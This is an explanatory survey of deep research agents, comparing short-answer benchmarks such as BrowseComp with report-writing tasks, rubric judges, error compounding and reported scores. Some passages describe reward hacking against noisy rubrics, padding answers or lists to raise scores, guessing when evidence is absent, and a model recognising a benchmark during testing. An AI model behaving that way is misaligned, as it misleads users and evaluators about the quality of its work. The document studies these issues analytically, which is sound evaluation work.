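# Deep research agents from single answers to written reports: how evaluation, reward and failure change

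## What deep research agents do, and how their task changed

Deep research agents are AI systems that search the web over many steps, read what they find, and then answer a question or write a report with citations. Each is built on a large language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT. While an ordinary chatbot replies from what its model learned in training, perhaps after a single search, a deep research agent keeps searching and uses what it reads to choose the next query. OpenAI said in *Introducing deep research* (2025), its launch post for one of the best-known products, that a report takes 5 to 30 minutes.

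Developers first tested these agents, and trained many of them, on questions with one short answer, which a program could check against an answer key. Users now also ask for long reports that draw on dozens of sources, and these reports have no answer key.

### A short question and a long one

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a short-answer task, which is to identify the material with a band gap of 0.9 electronvolts and a dislocation density of 4 × 10⁸ per square centimetre. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, and the dislocation density is the number of line-shaped faults that cross a given area of the crystal. The answer is gallium nitride, a semiconductor common in blue LEDs. An agent may need dozens of searches through technical papers to find this answer, which then takes only a moment to check.

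Questions like this are easier to write than to answer because the writer can start from the answer, a method that Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) call inversion in *Characterizing Deep Research*. They took papers whose measurements were listed in an earlier dataset, kept the numbers, hid the name of the material, and asked for both the material and the paper. They then checked by hand whether only one answer fitted. Where several did, they added more properties or accepted the extra answers as correct.

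The gallium nitride example has a flaw. A reference page at EPFL, the Swiss technical university, gives the material's band gap as 3.4 electronvolts, nearly four times the figure in the question. Sharma and colleagues may have miscopied the number, or it may describe something else in one paper. A program that compares answers with the key would not detect the discrepancy, because it checks only the name. An agent that used the usual value might even reject the expected answer.

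*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example of a report task from a benchmark. The request is for data and evidence for or against the hypothesis that an airport with 500,000 passengers a year can have significant, measurable social and economic effects on its region. A good reply needs studies of small airports, figures for jobs and spending, and some cases where the benefit failed to appear. It also needs to define "significant" and judge whether the airport brought the growth or followed it. The request leaves open which countries to cover and which measure of impact to prefer, so two competent analysts would write quite different reports, and both could be good.

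### How the agent works

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) contains a compact formal description of the process. At step $t$ the agent holds a research state $s_{t-1}$, which consists of its current plan, the evidence so far and its working notes. From that state it picks an action $a_t$: plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise. The action yields an output $o_t$. After a search or a reading step the output is material from the web; after the other three it is something the agent has made itself, such as a revised plan or a partial summary. The agent then updates its state,

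$$s_t = U(s_{t-1}, a_t, o_t),$$

and goes round again. After the last step it writes the report from the final state.

A finding can therefore reach the report only if it stays in the agent's state. This is a constraint because a long search can produce more text than the model can take in at once. *QUEST* (2026), a family of research agents, handles this by keeping compact summaries of what the agent has gathered. If a summary drops the caveat that a job estimate came from the airport's own consultants, the writing step cannot restore it without opening the source again.

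Deep research agents use simple tools, which Yu and colleagues reduce to three commands. A search command sends a query to a search engine and returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. A fetch command returns the contents of the page at one address. A stop command ends the search. Readers of the finished report can't easily tell whether the agent read a cited study or only its snippet, because the citation looks the same either way.

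On the material question, an agent might search for the two measurements together, open a few papers on semiconductor films, find a candidate, and search again to confirm it. On the airport question, it would more likely start by planning to look for economic impact studies, then critical work on how consultants produce them, then data for particular airports. Both kinds of run are long. When Yu and colleagues ran MiroThinker-30B, an open model, on four sets of short-answer tasks, it averaged between 42 and 62 steps per task.

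Deciding when to stop searching is harder when the task is a report. An agent looking for a material can stop once it has a candidate that fits every stated property, but it has no comparable test for whether it has read enough about airports. *Analytical Search* (2026) describes the stopping criteria of deep research as implicit, heuristic or user-driven, and in *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) the agent continues until it can write the report "with sufficient confidence". In practice, then, the search often ends when the model judges that it has enough.

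Commercial agents differ considerably in how they search. Java and colleagues examined the traces (records of searches, page visits and reasoning) from three products answering 19 questions about scientific datasets. Perplexity's agent consulted more than 40 sources per question on average but seldom backtracked. OpenAI's consulted more than 20, followed more separate lines of reasoning and backtracked most often. It also scored best, at 0.55 out of 1 on a measure that combines accuracy with completeness, against 0.41 for Perplexity. Google's Gemini tended to stop early and scored 0.35. The sample is small, and the researchers used another language model to count the branches and backtracking from summarised traces, so I would not rely on these search patterns to explain the scores. The results do suggest that the number of sources an agent consults is a poor guide to the quality of its answer.

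Many systems divide this work among several models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a common arrangement in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*. A planner breaks up the problem, a coordinator assigns the parts and checks the results, and several executors search, read and compute. They write that training such a system as a whole is still impractical, so most research trains a single model, usually the planner, connected directly to a few basic tools.

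### Deep search and deep research

Yu and colleagues give the agent the same three commands for both example tasks, but they distinguish the tasks by where the difficulty lies. Deep search requires the agent to locate a specific fact that may be many pages from any obvious starting point, while deep research requires it to reconcile sources, organise them and write a consistent analysis. By these definitions, the gallium nitride question is deep search and the airport question is deep research.

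Java and colleagues define deep research differently. They split the job into finding the claims that answer a query and writing them up, and define deep research by the finding alone. A query qualifies if it requires many "information units" (roughly, paragraphs) and if finding, processing or combining them takes real reasoning. They suggest rough thresholds of 20 units, ten searches and more than ten minutes of an expert's time. The length of the output doesn't matter, so a hard enough search for a material counts as deep research even if the answer is two words long. Whether a query counts also depends on what is already on the web. For example, listing Oscar-winning films adapted from books by women doesn't count if someone has already posted the list.

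This definition is attractive because it allows objective scoring. Two agents that find the same facts get the same score, regardless of their prose. But somebody has to write down the correct claims beforehand. That is feasible for the tasks Java and colleagues built, such as finding papers that use certain datasets, films that meet certain criteria, or flight incidents with official reports. It is much less feasible in the airport case, where the client mostly wants to know which studies belong in the answer and how much weight a consultant's estimate deserves.

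The dispute is partly about words, and usage still varies. Li and colleagues apply "deep research system" to anything that investigates over many steps and ends in either a concise answer or a cited report, and *QUEST* aims for one agent that does both. The broad sense is more convenient, since the same product often gets both kinds of request. The distinction that matters for measurement is between the tasks, because a short-answer task has an answer that someone can write down in advance and a report does not.

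### From question answering to commercial reports

Systems that gave short answers came before those that wrote reports. Early retrieval-augmented generation systems fetched documents from a fixed collection and had a language model use them to answer, typically in a single round. WebGPT, which OpenAI researchers presented in 2021, let the model browse the web. ReAct, from 2022, had the model alternate between written reasoning and actions, so the result of each action could change what it did next. Yu and colleagues place ReAct among the foundations of today's search agents.

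Researchers were also working on longer texts at the same time. STORM, a research system from 2024, gathered material by simulating questions from several points of view and then drafted Wikipedia-style articles. Companies soon turned the idea into products. According to Java and colleagues, Google launched first, in late 2024. OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025, and Perplexity and Grok came soon after. *SearchArt* (2026) adds Claude Research and Kimi-Researcher to the list of commercial systems. By October 2026, when TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) compared the four, all had a research mode.

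In its launch post, OpenAI promised reports "at the level of a research analyst" for people in finance, science, policy and engineering, but the public benchmarks it cited used questions with short, checkable answers. The agent scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, and about 67% on GAIA, a test of practical questions for AI assistants. OpenAI also had experts rate the agent on realistic tasks, but that evaluation was internal. The company listed limitations including invented facts, trouble telling authoritative information from rumour, and a frequent failure to convey uncertainty. Failure to convey uncertainty is hard to see in a two-word answer but could be the most serious fault in a report.

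Tests for reports appeared within months. In May 2025, Ning, Coelho and colleagues (2025) argued in *DeepResearchGym* that GAIA and similar tests were made for short expert answers and did not suit long synthesis. They instead used real search-engine queries that had led people to open several documents. The next month, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) published 100 report requests in *DeepResearch Bench*, including the airport question. Sharma and colleagues released their own collection in November.

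### Scoring and training

All of these are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring what a system produces. Short-answer benchmarks, such as BrowseComp, a 2025 test built around obscure facts, compare each answer with an answer key. According to *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), benchmark designers commonly use a judge, a second language model that reads and scores each report, because reports lack reference answers.

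The judge often works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one task. Sharma and colleagues had people write 20 to 43 criteria for each request, with weights from −5 to 5 and negative weights for faults. A rubric for the airport might award points for a sourced estimate of jobs and for at least one contrary case, and deduct points if the report treats rising passenger numbers as proof of regional growth. The judge goes through the criteria one at a time, and a program adds up the scores.

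Developers can use the same kinds of score for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a number called the reward, and undergoes an adjustment that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely next time. Li and colleagues write the usual reward for a research agent as

$$R(q,\tau) = g(\hat{y}(\tau),\, y^*_q),$$

where $q$ is the question, $\tau$ is the whole sequence of actions and results, $\hat{y}(\tau)$ is the answer the agent arrived at, $y^*_q$ is the answer in the key, and $g$ measures how well the two match. Nobody has to show the agent how to search. A question, its answer and a dependable $g$ are enough, and the agent works out its own methods by trial and error. OpenAI trained its agent by reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks.

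The airport question has no $y^*_q$. A developer can instead train the model on a judge's rubric scores, and the model will then learn whatever raises those scores. Researchers have studied empirically, in several ways, how closely this matches learning to write a better report.

Some researchers use formal arguments to prove when a long text must be harder to check than a short one, but these results apply to real agents only if the assumptions hold for them. Others use benchmarks to compare many systems on the same tasks, though any weakness in the scoring rule also affects the ranking. Researchers look for such weaknesses by testing the judges. They compare a judge's marks with those of human experts, or plant known errors in a report and count how many the judge catches. A good result on the planted-error test covers only the kinds of error that researchers thought to plant.

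Error analyses start from the trace and can locate the step where a run went wrong. However, researchers devise the error categories themselves and often have another model sort the errors, as Yu and colleagues did with GPT-5. Audits of deployed systems examine the reports that customers receive, so they are the best guide to errors in practice, but they reveal little about the causes. Companies also revise their products without notice, so Du and colleagues had to record when they collected each agent's reports. The training experiment is the strongest design for finding causes, because researchers change the reward, hold the rest of the training fixed and see what the agent does differently. The agents in these experiments are often smaller than commercial ones, so an effect that is clear in the laboratory may be weaker or stronger in a product.

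## Why a report is harder to check than an answer

With $\hat{y}$ for the agent's answer and $y^*$ for the one in the key, the score for a short answer is

$$S(\hat{y}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y} \text{ matches } y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A program can compute this without the agent's sources, or even the question.

Yu and colleagues write report generation as $r = f_\theta(q, \mathcal{D})$, where a model with parameters $\theta$ turns a question $q$ and collected evidence $\mathcal{D}$ into a report $r$. They judge the report on three measures. Factual grounding, $G(r,\mathcal{D})$, is the extent to which the evidence supports what the report states. Cross-source consistency, $C(r,\mathcal{D})$, is how well the report reconciles its sources. Task completeness, $U(r,q)$, is how fully the report does what the user asked. A good report has to do well on all three.

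None of the three measures uses $y^*$, and two of them depend on $\mathcal{D}$, which the agent collected itself. Suppose an agent working on the airport question reads only studies that airports commissioned. It could support every sentence from that evidence and find little disagreement to reconcile. The missing studies would count against it only under $U$, and the question doesn't list the studies a complete report should include.

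### Hard to find, easy to check

Short-answer benchmarks rely on answers being easier to check than to find, which Jason Wei, the lead author of BrowseComp, calls asymmetry of verification. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives BrowseComp as another example, where finding an answer may mean browsing hundreds of websites, but someone who already has a candidate can search directly for whether it fits the stated conditions. Doing some of the work in advance can widen the gap. Once someone has done the research for an answer key, each new answer takes almost no effort to score. According to *DeepSearchQA* (2026), benchmark designers chose the single-answer format because it made grading cheap, objective and automatic.

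Wei lists essays among the tasks that can be harder to check than to do, since checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Synthesis makes checking harder still. A checker can look up a material's band gap, but to assess a claim that the evidence on small airports is mixed, they must have read a fair share of that evidence, which is most of the original job. Inversion doesn't help either, because nobody can start from a verdict on small airports and work back to a question that has no other good answer.

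The essay then proposes a "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Short-answer tasks usually have the first four. Reports lack the first two and do poorly on the fourth, but they do better on the fifth, because one report can be somewhat better than another. *QUEST* makes use of this, noting that a single-answer question usually gives a right-or-wrong reward, while scoring against a list of criteria can show how close the agent came. The "law" is a generalisation from past benchmarks about how easy training is, and it doesn't imply that agents can't learn to write good reports.

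### Many good reports, and no list of what is missing

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Simple QA to Deep Research*, observe that a deep research task can be done in more than one way and has more than one acceptable answer. They add that its scope is hard to set, because a request that is too broad has no boundary and one that is too narrow becomes a checklist. A scoring rule that rewarded resemblance to a single reference report would mark down good alternatives, but accepting any competent report would require someone to judge competence, and experts disagree about that. Du and colleagues had three experts rate the reports of four agents on each of 50 Chinese tasks. The ratings on 13 tasks were so inconsistent that the researchers excluded those tasks from part of their analysis. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses the ratings, reports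 68.44% agreement between annotators.

Omissions are a separate problem, and two standard measures show why. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, divide a long output into small units and define

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\mathbf{u} \cap \hat{\mathbf{u}}|}{U_{\text{gen}}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\mathbf{u} \cap \hat{\mathbf{u}}|}{U_{\text{gt}}},$$

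where $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ is the set of units the model produced, $\mathbf{u}$ is the set in the correct output, and $U_{\text{gen}}$ and $U_{\text{gt}}$ are the sizes of the two sets. A checker can estimate the precision of a report by going through its claims. Recall requires $U_{\text{gt}}$, the number of things that ought to be there. Amit and colleagues know this number because they built their tasks around it. One task, for example, is to list every animal mentioned in a passage.

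Nobody has that number for the airport question. A report could cite eight studies that found regional benefits and leave out four that found none. Every sentence in it could pass a check, and the reader would not know that four studies were missing.

In the tests by Amit and colleagues, precision and recall had a correlation of 0.98, so they reported only precision. Precision alone would be an unsafe measure for written reports, because a matrix has a set number of entries, whereas a report writer can raise precision by leaving out whatever is hard to establish. Training on short answers may not discourage such omissions, since *DeepSearchQA* argues that the single-answer format rewards finding one precise fact over collecting everything relevant.

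### Opening the sources

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) write in *DeepFact* that a single claim in a technical report can take hours to verify and that one report may contain hundreds. They asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from reports in their own fields, including some hidden test claims that the researchers already knew to be true or false. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. About four in five of these claims were false, so the specialists must have accepted at least roughly a quarter of the false ones. The full benchmark of 944 claims took more than 400 expert-hours, or about 25 minutes per claim.

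Automatic checking is cheaper but still costly. The checking agent that Huang and colleagues built, running on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, cost $1.16 per claim and was 83.4% accurate. At those rates, checking a report with 60 claims would cost about $70, and the agent would misjudge about ten of them. Checking claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

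A claim can also match its source and still be wrong. Huang and colleagues point out that the source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Some claims have no citation because the agent assembled them from several documents. The verdict often falls between yes and no. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark that compares reports, instructs its judge to count evidence for part of an assertion as partial support and not to assume that different ranges contradict one another. For example, two estimates of the jobs at an airport may differ because one counts only people who work on the site, and the judge has to notice this to apply $C(r,\mathcal{D})$ properly.

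Some verdicts go out of date, because passenger numbers change within a year and a new study can overturn an old finding. The writer of a short question can choose a settled fact or name a date, but a report on a current subject has to use the latest facts. Huang and colleagues treat their labels as provisional. If a checking model disagrees with a label and offers better evidence, an auditor can change the label, so every published score is tied to a particular version of the benchmark. After three rounds of audits, accuracy on the hidden claims had risen from 60.8% to 90.9%. That gain came from correcting mistakes, but the same procedure can update labels when new evidence appears.

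### One number for several qualities

Rankings and training both need a single score, so somebody has to combine the marks for separate qualities. Du and colleagues, for instance, have a judge mark comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability, then take a weighted average. An average lets a high mark on one quality offset a low mark on another. A report with 0.2 for grounding, 0.9 for consistency and 1.0 for completeness averages 0.7, the same as a report with 0.7 on each. A reader who plans to act on the findings should much prefer the report with 0.7 on each. Scoring each report by its lowest mark would separate the two and come closer to what Yu and colleagues ask for. *DeepSynth-Eval* (2026) also criticizes overall scores from a language model because they don't verify which specific facts a report covers and they carry the judge's biases.

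*Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem by assuming that each report $r$ on a question $q$ has a true quality $Q(r; q, \mathcal{E}_q)$, where $\mathcal{E}_q$ stands for the evidence and the evaluation setting for that question. The paper calls $Q$ latent, meaning that nobody observes it directly. Training instead uses a reward that a model computes from criteria it has selected. This reward is a proxy for $Q$ and is useful only to the extent that the two rise and fall together.

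A longer answer can score higher on a rubric without being more useful, because it has more chances to satisfy the criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses HealthBench, which uses rubrics to grade answers to health questions. To adjust for length, OpenAI deducts points for answers above 2,000 characters and adds points for shorter ones. GPT-5.5 beat the newer GPT-6 Astra by 58.4 to 56.9 before the adjustment, but Astra led by 58.3 to 56.5 after it. Research reports are much longer than health answers, so they leave even more room for padding.

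Proxy scores can also hide differences between reports. In early trials, Du and colleagues found that a judge reading reports one at a time tended to give them all high marks. Flaws in a score matter more when it is also the training reward. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* warns that noisy or incomplete rubrics encourage reward hacking, in which the agent raises its score without writing a better report.

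A match with an answer key is also a proxy for research skill, since a correct response may not come from valid reasoning, as Yu and colleagues note. But the match is about as good a proxy as there is for whether the answer is right.

### Sixty claims at 97%

Suppose a report makes 60 factual claims, each with a 97% chance of being right, and suppose the errors are independent. The chance that the whole report is free of error is

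$$0.97^{60} \approx 0.16.$$

About five reports in six would therefore contain at least one mistake, and the average across all reports would be 1.8 mistakes. The same agent would get a one-claim answer right 97% of the time. It would need to get 98.9% of claims right to have an even chance of writing a report with no mistakes, and 99.8% right to have a 90% chance.

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) discusses the same formula for tokens, the word fragments that language models produce one by one. It repeats an earlier argument that errors are not spread evenly, because only 5 to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context. Unevenness alone doesn't improve the odds of a clean report. If 50 of the claims are 99.9% reliable and the other ten are 82.5% reliable, the average is still 97%, and the chance of a clean report falls slightly, to 14%. But a checker who can recognise the ten risky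 claims has much less to do.

The independence assumption matters more. Suppose instead that the 60 claims rest on 12 sources, five claims to each, and that the agent has a 3% chance of misreading each source and getting all five of its claims wrong. Each claim is still 97% likely to be right, and the average is still 1.8 mistakes per report. But the chance of a clean report rises to $0.97^{12}$, or about 69%, and the remaining 31% of reports each have at least five wrong claims. If errors cluster like this, the calculation behind the 16% figure overstates how often reports contain mistakes and understates how many mistakes a flawed report contains.

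There is good evidence that errors in long outputs depend on one another. Amit and colleagues found that when 15% of the earlier units were wrong, later units were right only about half the time. To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, they used a task in which the model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its complementary letter. They altered the earlier part of the model's output and had it regenerate a later letter. Adding errors lowered accuracy more than correcting errors raised it. Length had a separate effect, which mostly levelled off by about 67 units. These models were not searching the web, so the result applies to deep research agents only by analogy.

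The 97% may be too high. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), almost all the models were more accurate when they answered factual questions one at a time than when they covered the same facts in one long reply. An error rate measured on short questions is therefore likely to be too low for a report.

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, allows a rough comparison with real use. For o3, 12.7% of claims were wrong and the average response had 7.7 correct claims, or about 8.8 claims in total. If errors were independent, about 70% of responses would contain at least one, but the chart shows a major error in only 22%. For gpt-5-thinking, the same calculation gives 29%, and the chart shows 4.8%. Part of the difference could be due to errors clustering in the same responses,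 and part to minor errors, which the calculation includes but the chart's count of faulty responses does not. The calculation also counts a wrong date the same as a wrong conclusion, though most readers would not consider them equally serious.

### Is the difference one of kind or degree?

Grading short answers also takes judgement, but mistakes are easy to fix. A program that compares strings needs a rule to accept both "GaN" and "gallium nitride". The answer key may also contain a mistake or omit a second correct answer. A reviewer who adds the missing answer to the key corrects the score of every agent that takes the test. A ruling on a sentence in a report, however, is mostly useful for that report. Huang and colleagues labelled 944 claims from 20 reports, and the next agent will write different sentences.

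A stronger objection is that judges can check much of what a report contains. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) describes tools that split a long answer into separate claims and look each one up. This also helps researchers distinguish sentences that state facts from those that draw inferences beyond them. Wang and colleagues built 500 tasks on a similar principle. The model GPT-5.5 researches a simple question, records its findings as checkpoints, and uses leftover leads to make the question harder. After an average of about 14 rounds, a task has about 105 checkpoints, and the judge marks each one as met or not met. Writing the checkpoints beforehand applies the advance work that Wei recommends to reports. Human reviewers rated the coverage of important points as good in all 100 tasks they examined. Still, the checkpoints come from what GPT-5.5 found, so a report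 earns nothing extra for including a study that the model missed.

The airport report is hard to check because it is open-ended, not because it is long. The product of two large matrices is also a long output, but it has only one correct version, so Amit and colleagues can check every entry with a program. *QUEST* uses a tree of criteria for both verifiable and open-ended tasks. For verifiable tasks, a script marks each criterion at the tips of the tree as true or false. For open-ended tasks, a judge scores qualities such as insight from 0 to 10, using a reference report for comparison.

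Checking 60 claims takes more work than checking one and leaves more room for mistakes, but the method is the same and more resources help. More resources don't solve the problem of checking what a report includes and how it weighs it, because competent analysts make those choices differently. Opening every source behind an airport report and confirming every sentence would not supply an answer key for them. A client could avoid some of these choices by narrowing the request, say to the number of jobs at five named airports in a given year, but that would turn the report into five short-answer tasks.

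## What short-answer benchmarks measure

AI companies commonly report BrowseComp scores when they launch new models. OpenAI released the benchmark in April 2025 with 1,266 questions. The question writers started from obscure facts and worked backward to the questions. The answers are short and easy to verify, according to LLM Reference's score-tracking page, *BrowseComp*. They also don't change over time, and the evidence for them is scattered across the open web, according to LLM Stats' page on a variant of the benchmark, *BrowseComp Long Context 256k*.

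For example, a question writer might pick a small airport and collect three facts about it from separate pages: it opened in the 1950s, its first manager later became mayor of the town, and a film crew once dressed its terminal as a hospital. The question asks which airport fits all three facts. Since no single page mentions all three, pasting the question into a search engine probably won't help. The agent has to choose the clue that rules out the most airports, list some candidates and test them against the other clues.

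A judge then compares the agent's answer with the key. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, for instance, the judge was an earlier model, Opus 4.7, which only had to decide whether two short phrases named the same thing.

Short-answer benchmarks leave out much of what users ask for. The agent never has to work out what a vague request means, choose between defensible conclusions, notice that a figure is out of date, or write more than a line. In *DRACO*, a benchmark of report tasks from the search company Perplexity, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept that closed-ended tests exercise critical skills such as planning and retrieval. But they argue that most real deep research tasks call for human-like judgement and open-ended analysis.

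GAIA (2023) is broader than BrowseComp, and its questions are less obscure. Each of its 466 questions also has one short answer, but an agent may need to read a spreadsheet, interpret an image or do some arithmetic as well as browse. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. GAIA therefore mostly tests whether an assistant can combine ordinary tools without making mistakes, while BrowseComp tests how persistently and cleverly it can search.

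### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

OpenAI's first deep research agent answered 51.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly, and its later ChatGPT agent answered 68.9%, according to *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, Wizwand's collection of published results. The leaderboard site Steel.dev lists later scores of 77.9% for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, 85.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and 90.1% for GPT-5.5 Pro in April. In September, OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* reported 91.5% for the new model, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5.

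Chinese developers have since reported slightly higher figures. LLM Reference lists 92.1% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and 91.9% for Meituan's LongCat-2.5 in November. The best system's error rate has fallen from about 50% to about 8% in less than two years.

Some developers also run several agents at once on the same question. Steel.dev lists single-agent and multi-agent scores for the five models below. R&D World (2026), a trade publication citing Anthropic's system cards, gives the same figures for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

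| Model | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 86.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol beats Mythos 5 when each works as a single agent, but with several agents Mythos 5 comes out ahead. A team can do more searching than a single agent, so part of the gain may come from the extra searching rather than from skill in coordination.

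Small differences near the top of the ranking mean little. One percentage point is about 13 questions, so GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol comes to 14 questions out of 1,266. The standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 0.8 percentage points for a score of 91.5%. A fresh set of questions of the same kind could plausibly reverse the order. The compiled figures also contain discrepancies as large as some of these leads. For Claude Mythos Preview, R&D World gives 87.9% and Steel.dev gives 86.9%.

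How developers set up a run can matter much more. When a search outgrows what the model can take in at once, the developer has to decide what to do with the older material. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 78.6% on BrowseComp when the system discarded the whole history each time it grew too long, and 69.0% when a simpler method condensed the history instead. A BrowseComp score therefore reflects the model, its tools, its budget and how the system handles long histories.

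Discarding an agent's history makes sense when the task is to find one name. An agent that has read 200 pages about the wrong airport may do best to start over, and it loses nothing that the final answer needs. But an agent writing a report on the economic effects of small airports would lose the studies it had read. A developer who tunes a system for BrowseComp could therefore choose a method that raises its score but makes its reports worse.

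Longer runs can also make up for a model's small size. AREX-2, a research agent from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, uses a 27-billion-parameter model, small by current standards. With up to 1,500 turns allowed per question, it scored 84.0%, close to GPT-5.5's 84.4%. Its developers had also fine-tuned the model, so the long runs only partly explain the score.

### What a single match does well

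Scoring takes so little effort that a developer can run all 1,266 questions after every change to an agent and see at once whether the change helped. Having experts grade 1,266 reports instead would take years of work.

Different testers should also get similar results. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying weights, so comparing their reported scores is a rough test of this. Anthropic reported 88.0% for Mythos 5, a third party reported 88.0% for Fable 5, and OpenAI listed Fable 5 at 87.4%, a gap of about eight questions. However, these may not be three separate measurements, because companies sometimes copy each other's published figures.

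Short-answer benchmarks are also hard to game. A judge that sees only an answer and a key can't be swayed by a confident tone, tidy headings or extra pages. Blind guessing almost never produces the name of an obscure airport, whereas it scores 25% on average on a multiple-choice test with four options. The main trick left to an agent is to name several candidates in case the judge accepts any of them, which the grading instructions can forbid.

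### Leaked answers, second answers and lucky ones

BrowseComp has been public since April 2025, and the agents that take it can use the web. An answer can leak into a model's training text, or the agent can find it during the run, perhaps in the appendix of a paper that quotes the question. Thirteen leaked answers would add a percentage point if the agent would otherwise have missed them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised BrowseComp while taking it. Developers can block pages known to contain answers and search the traces for other pages that do, but a trace may not show that the model had memorised an answer.

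Questions with a second valid answer instead lower the scores of good agents. Inversion makes such questions hard to avoid. The writer of the airport question knows that one airport fits the three clues but hasn't checked every other airport. An agent that finds another one that fits gets zero, even if its research was faultless. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%, missing about 108 questions. The answer key may be wrong or incomplete for some of these, and such questions will make up a growing share of the misses as scores rise. Scores could then improve because agents learn to guess what the question writer had in mind.

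An agent can also reach the right answer through poor research. It might check only two of the three clues and stop at an airport that fits both, which will usually be right because the clues are so specific. Or it might have recalled the airport from training without opening a page. Yu and colleagues point out that when the answer is wrong, the score also gives little indication of what caused the failure. An agent that never found the right page and one that found it but misread the name both get zero.

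Getting the answer by luck does no harm if the user only wants the name of the airport. It matters more when researchers use the score to predict how the agent will behave on other tasks. An agent that habitually leaves the last clue unchecked could do well on BrowseComp and then fill a report with statements it never confirmed.

The scoring rule also encourages guessing. An agent that says it couldn't find the answer gets zero, the same as one that names the wrong airport, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average. An agent that filled ten gaps in a report with such guesses would add, on average, nine false statements and one true one. Agents get no practice on BrowseComp at recognising that the evidence isn't there, because every question has an answer.

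### When the answer is a list

Some benchmarks ask for a complete list instead of a single fact. *DeepSearchQA*, for example, has 900 prompts across 17 fields, and many require the agent to find every item that meets certain conditions. Java and colleagues used similar tasks about films and flight incidents. The agent has to gather items from many pages, recognise when two names refer to the same thing, and decide when the list is complete.

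Exact matching is too harsh for this format because one missing item would cancel all the others. Researchers instead measure precision and recall, counting each item on the list as one unit, and often combine the two as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which is high only when both are high.

Suppose a request asks for all the airports in a region that have published an economic impact study, and the correct list has 20 names. An agent that returns 18 names, 16 of them correct, has a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.80, so its $F_1$ is 0.84. An agent that returns only ten names, all correct, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.5, so its $F_1$ is 0.67. An agent that returns 40 names, including all 20 correct ones, also gets 0.67. Exact matching would give all three agents zero.

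The cautious and careless agents tie, but a client would probably not see them as equal. A client with time to check can cross 20 wrong names off the careless agent's list, but nothing in the cautious agent's list shows that ten names are missing. *DeepSearchQA* found both habits in the agents it tested. Some stopped too early, and others padded their lists with doubtful items to raise recall.

List tasks are closer to reports because, unlike single-answer questions, they measure omissions. Somebody must still compile the full list beforehand, and an incomplete key would penalise an agent for finding an item the compilers had missed. The criteria for inclusion must also be precise. "Airports that have published an economic impact study" is workable, but "the important studies of small airports" isn't, because people disagree about which studies are important. Even a list of all 20 studies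 wouldn't show whether the agent had noticed that the airports paid for most of them.

### From a search score to a report

A high BrowseComp score is good evidence that an agent can find facts that are hard to find, at least when given a large budget. This matters for reports too, because an agent can't weigh a study it never found. On the airport question, a strong searcher is more likely to find the one regional study that contradicts the rest. But it may not look for that study, because it has no list of clues that the study must fit.

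An agent with a low score on a short-answer benchmark could still write a sound report if it read carefully. Many report requests concern subjects where the main sources are easy to find and the hard part is comparing them, so middling search skills may be enough.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% on BrowseComp, according to Steel.dev, but Zhong and colleagues gave it only 59.8% on the report tasks in *DRACO*, which a judge marks against expert-written rubrics. The two scores can't be compared directly, because *DRACO*'s designers deliberately kept scores away from the top of the scale by sending a task back for revision whenever Perplexity's own agent scored above 90% on it.

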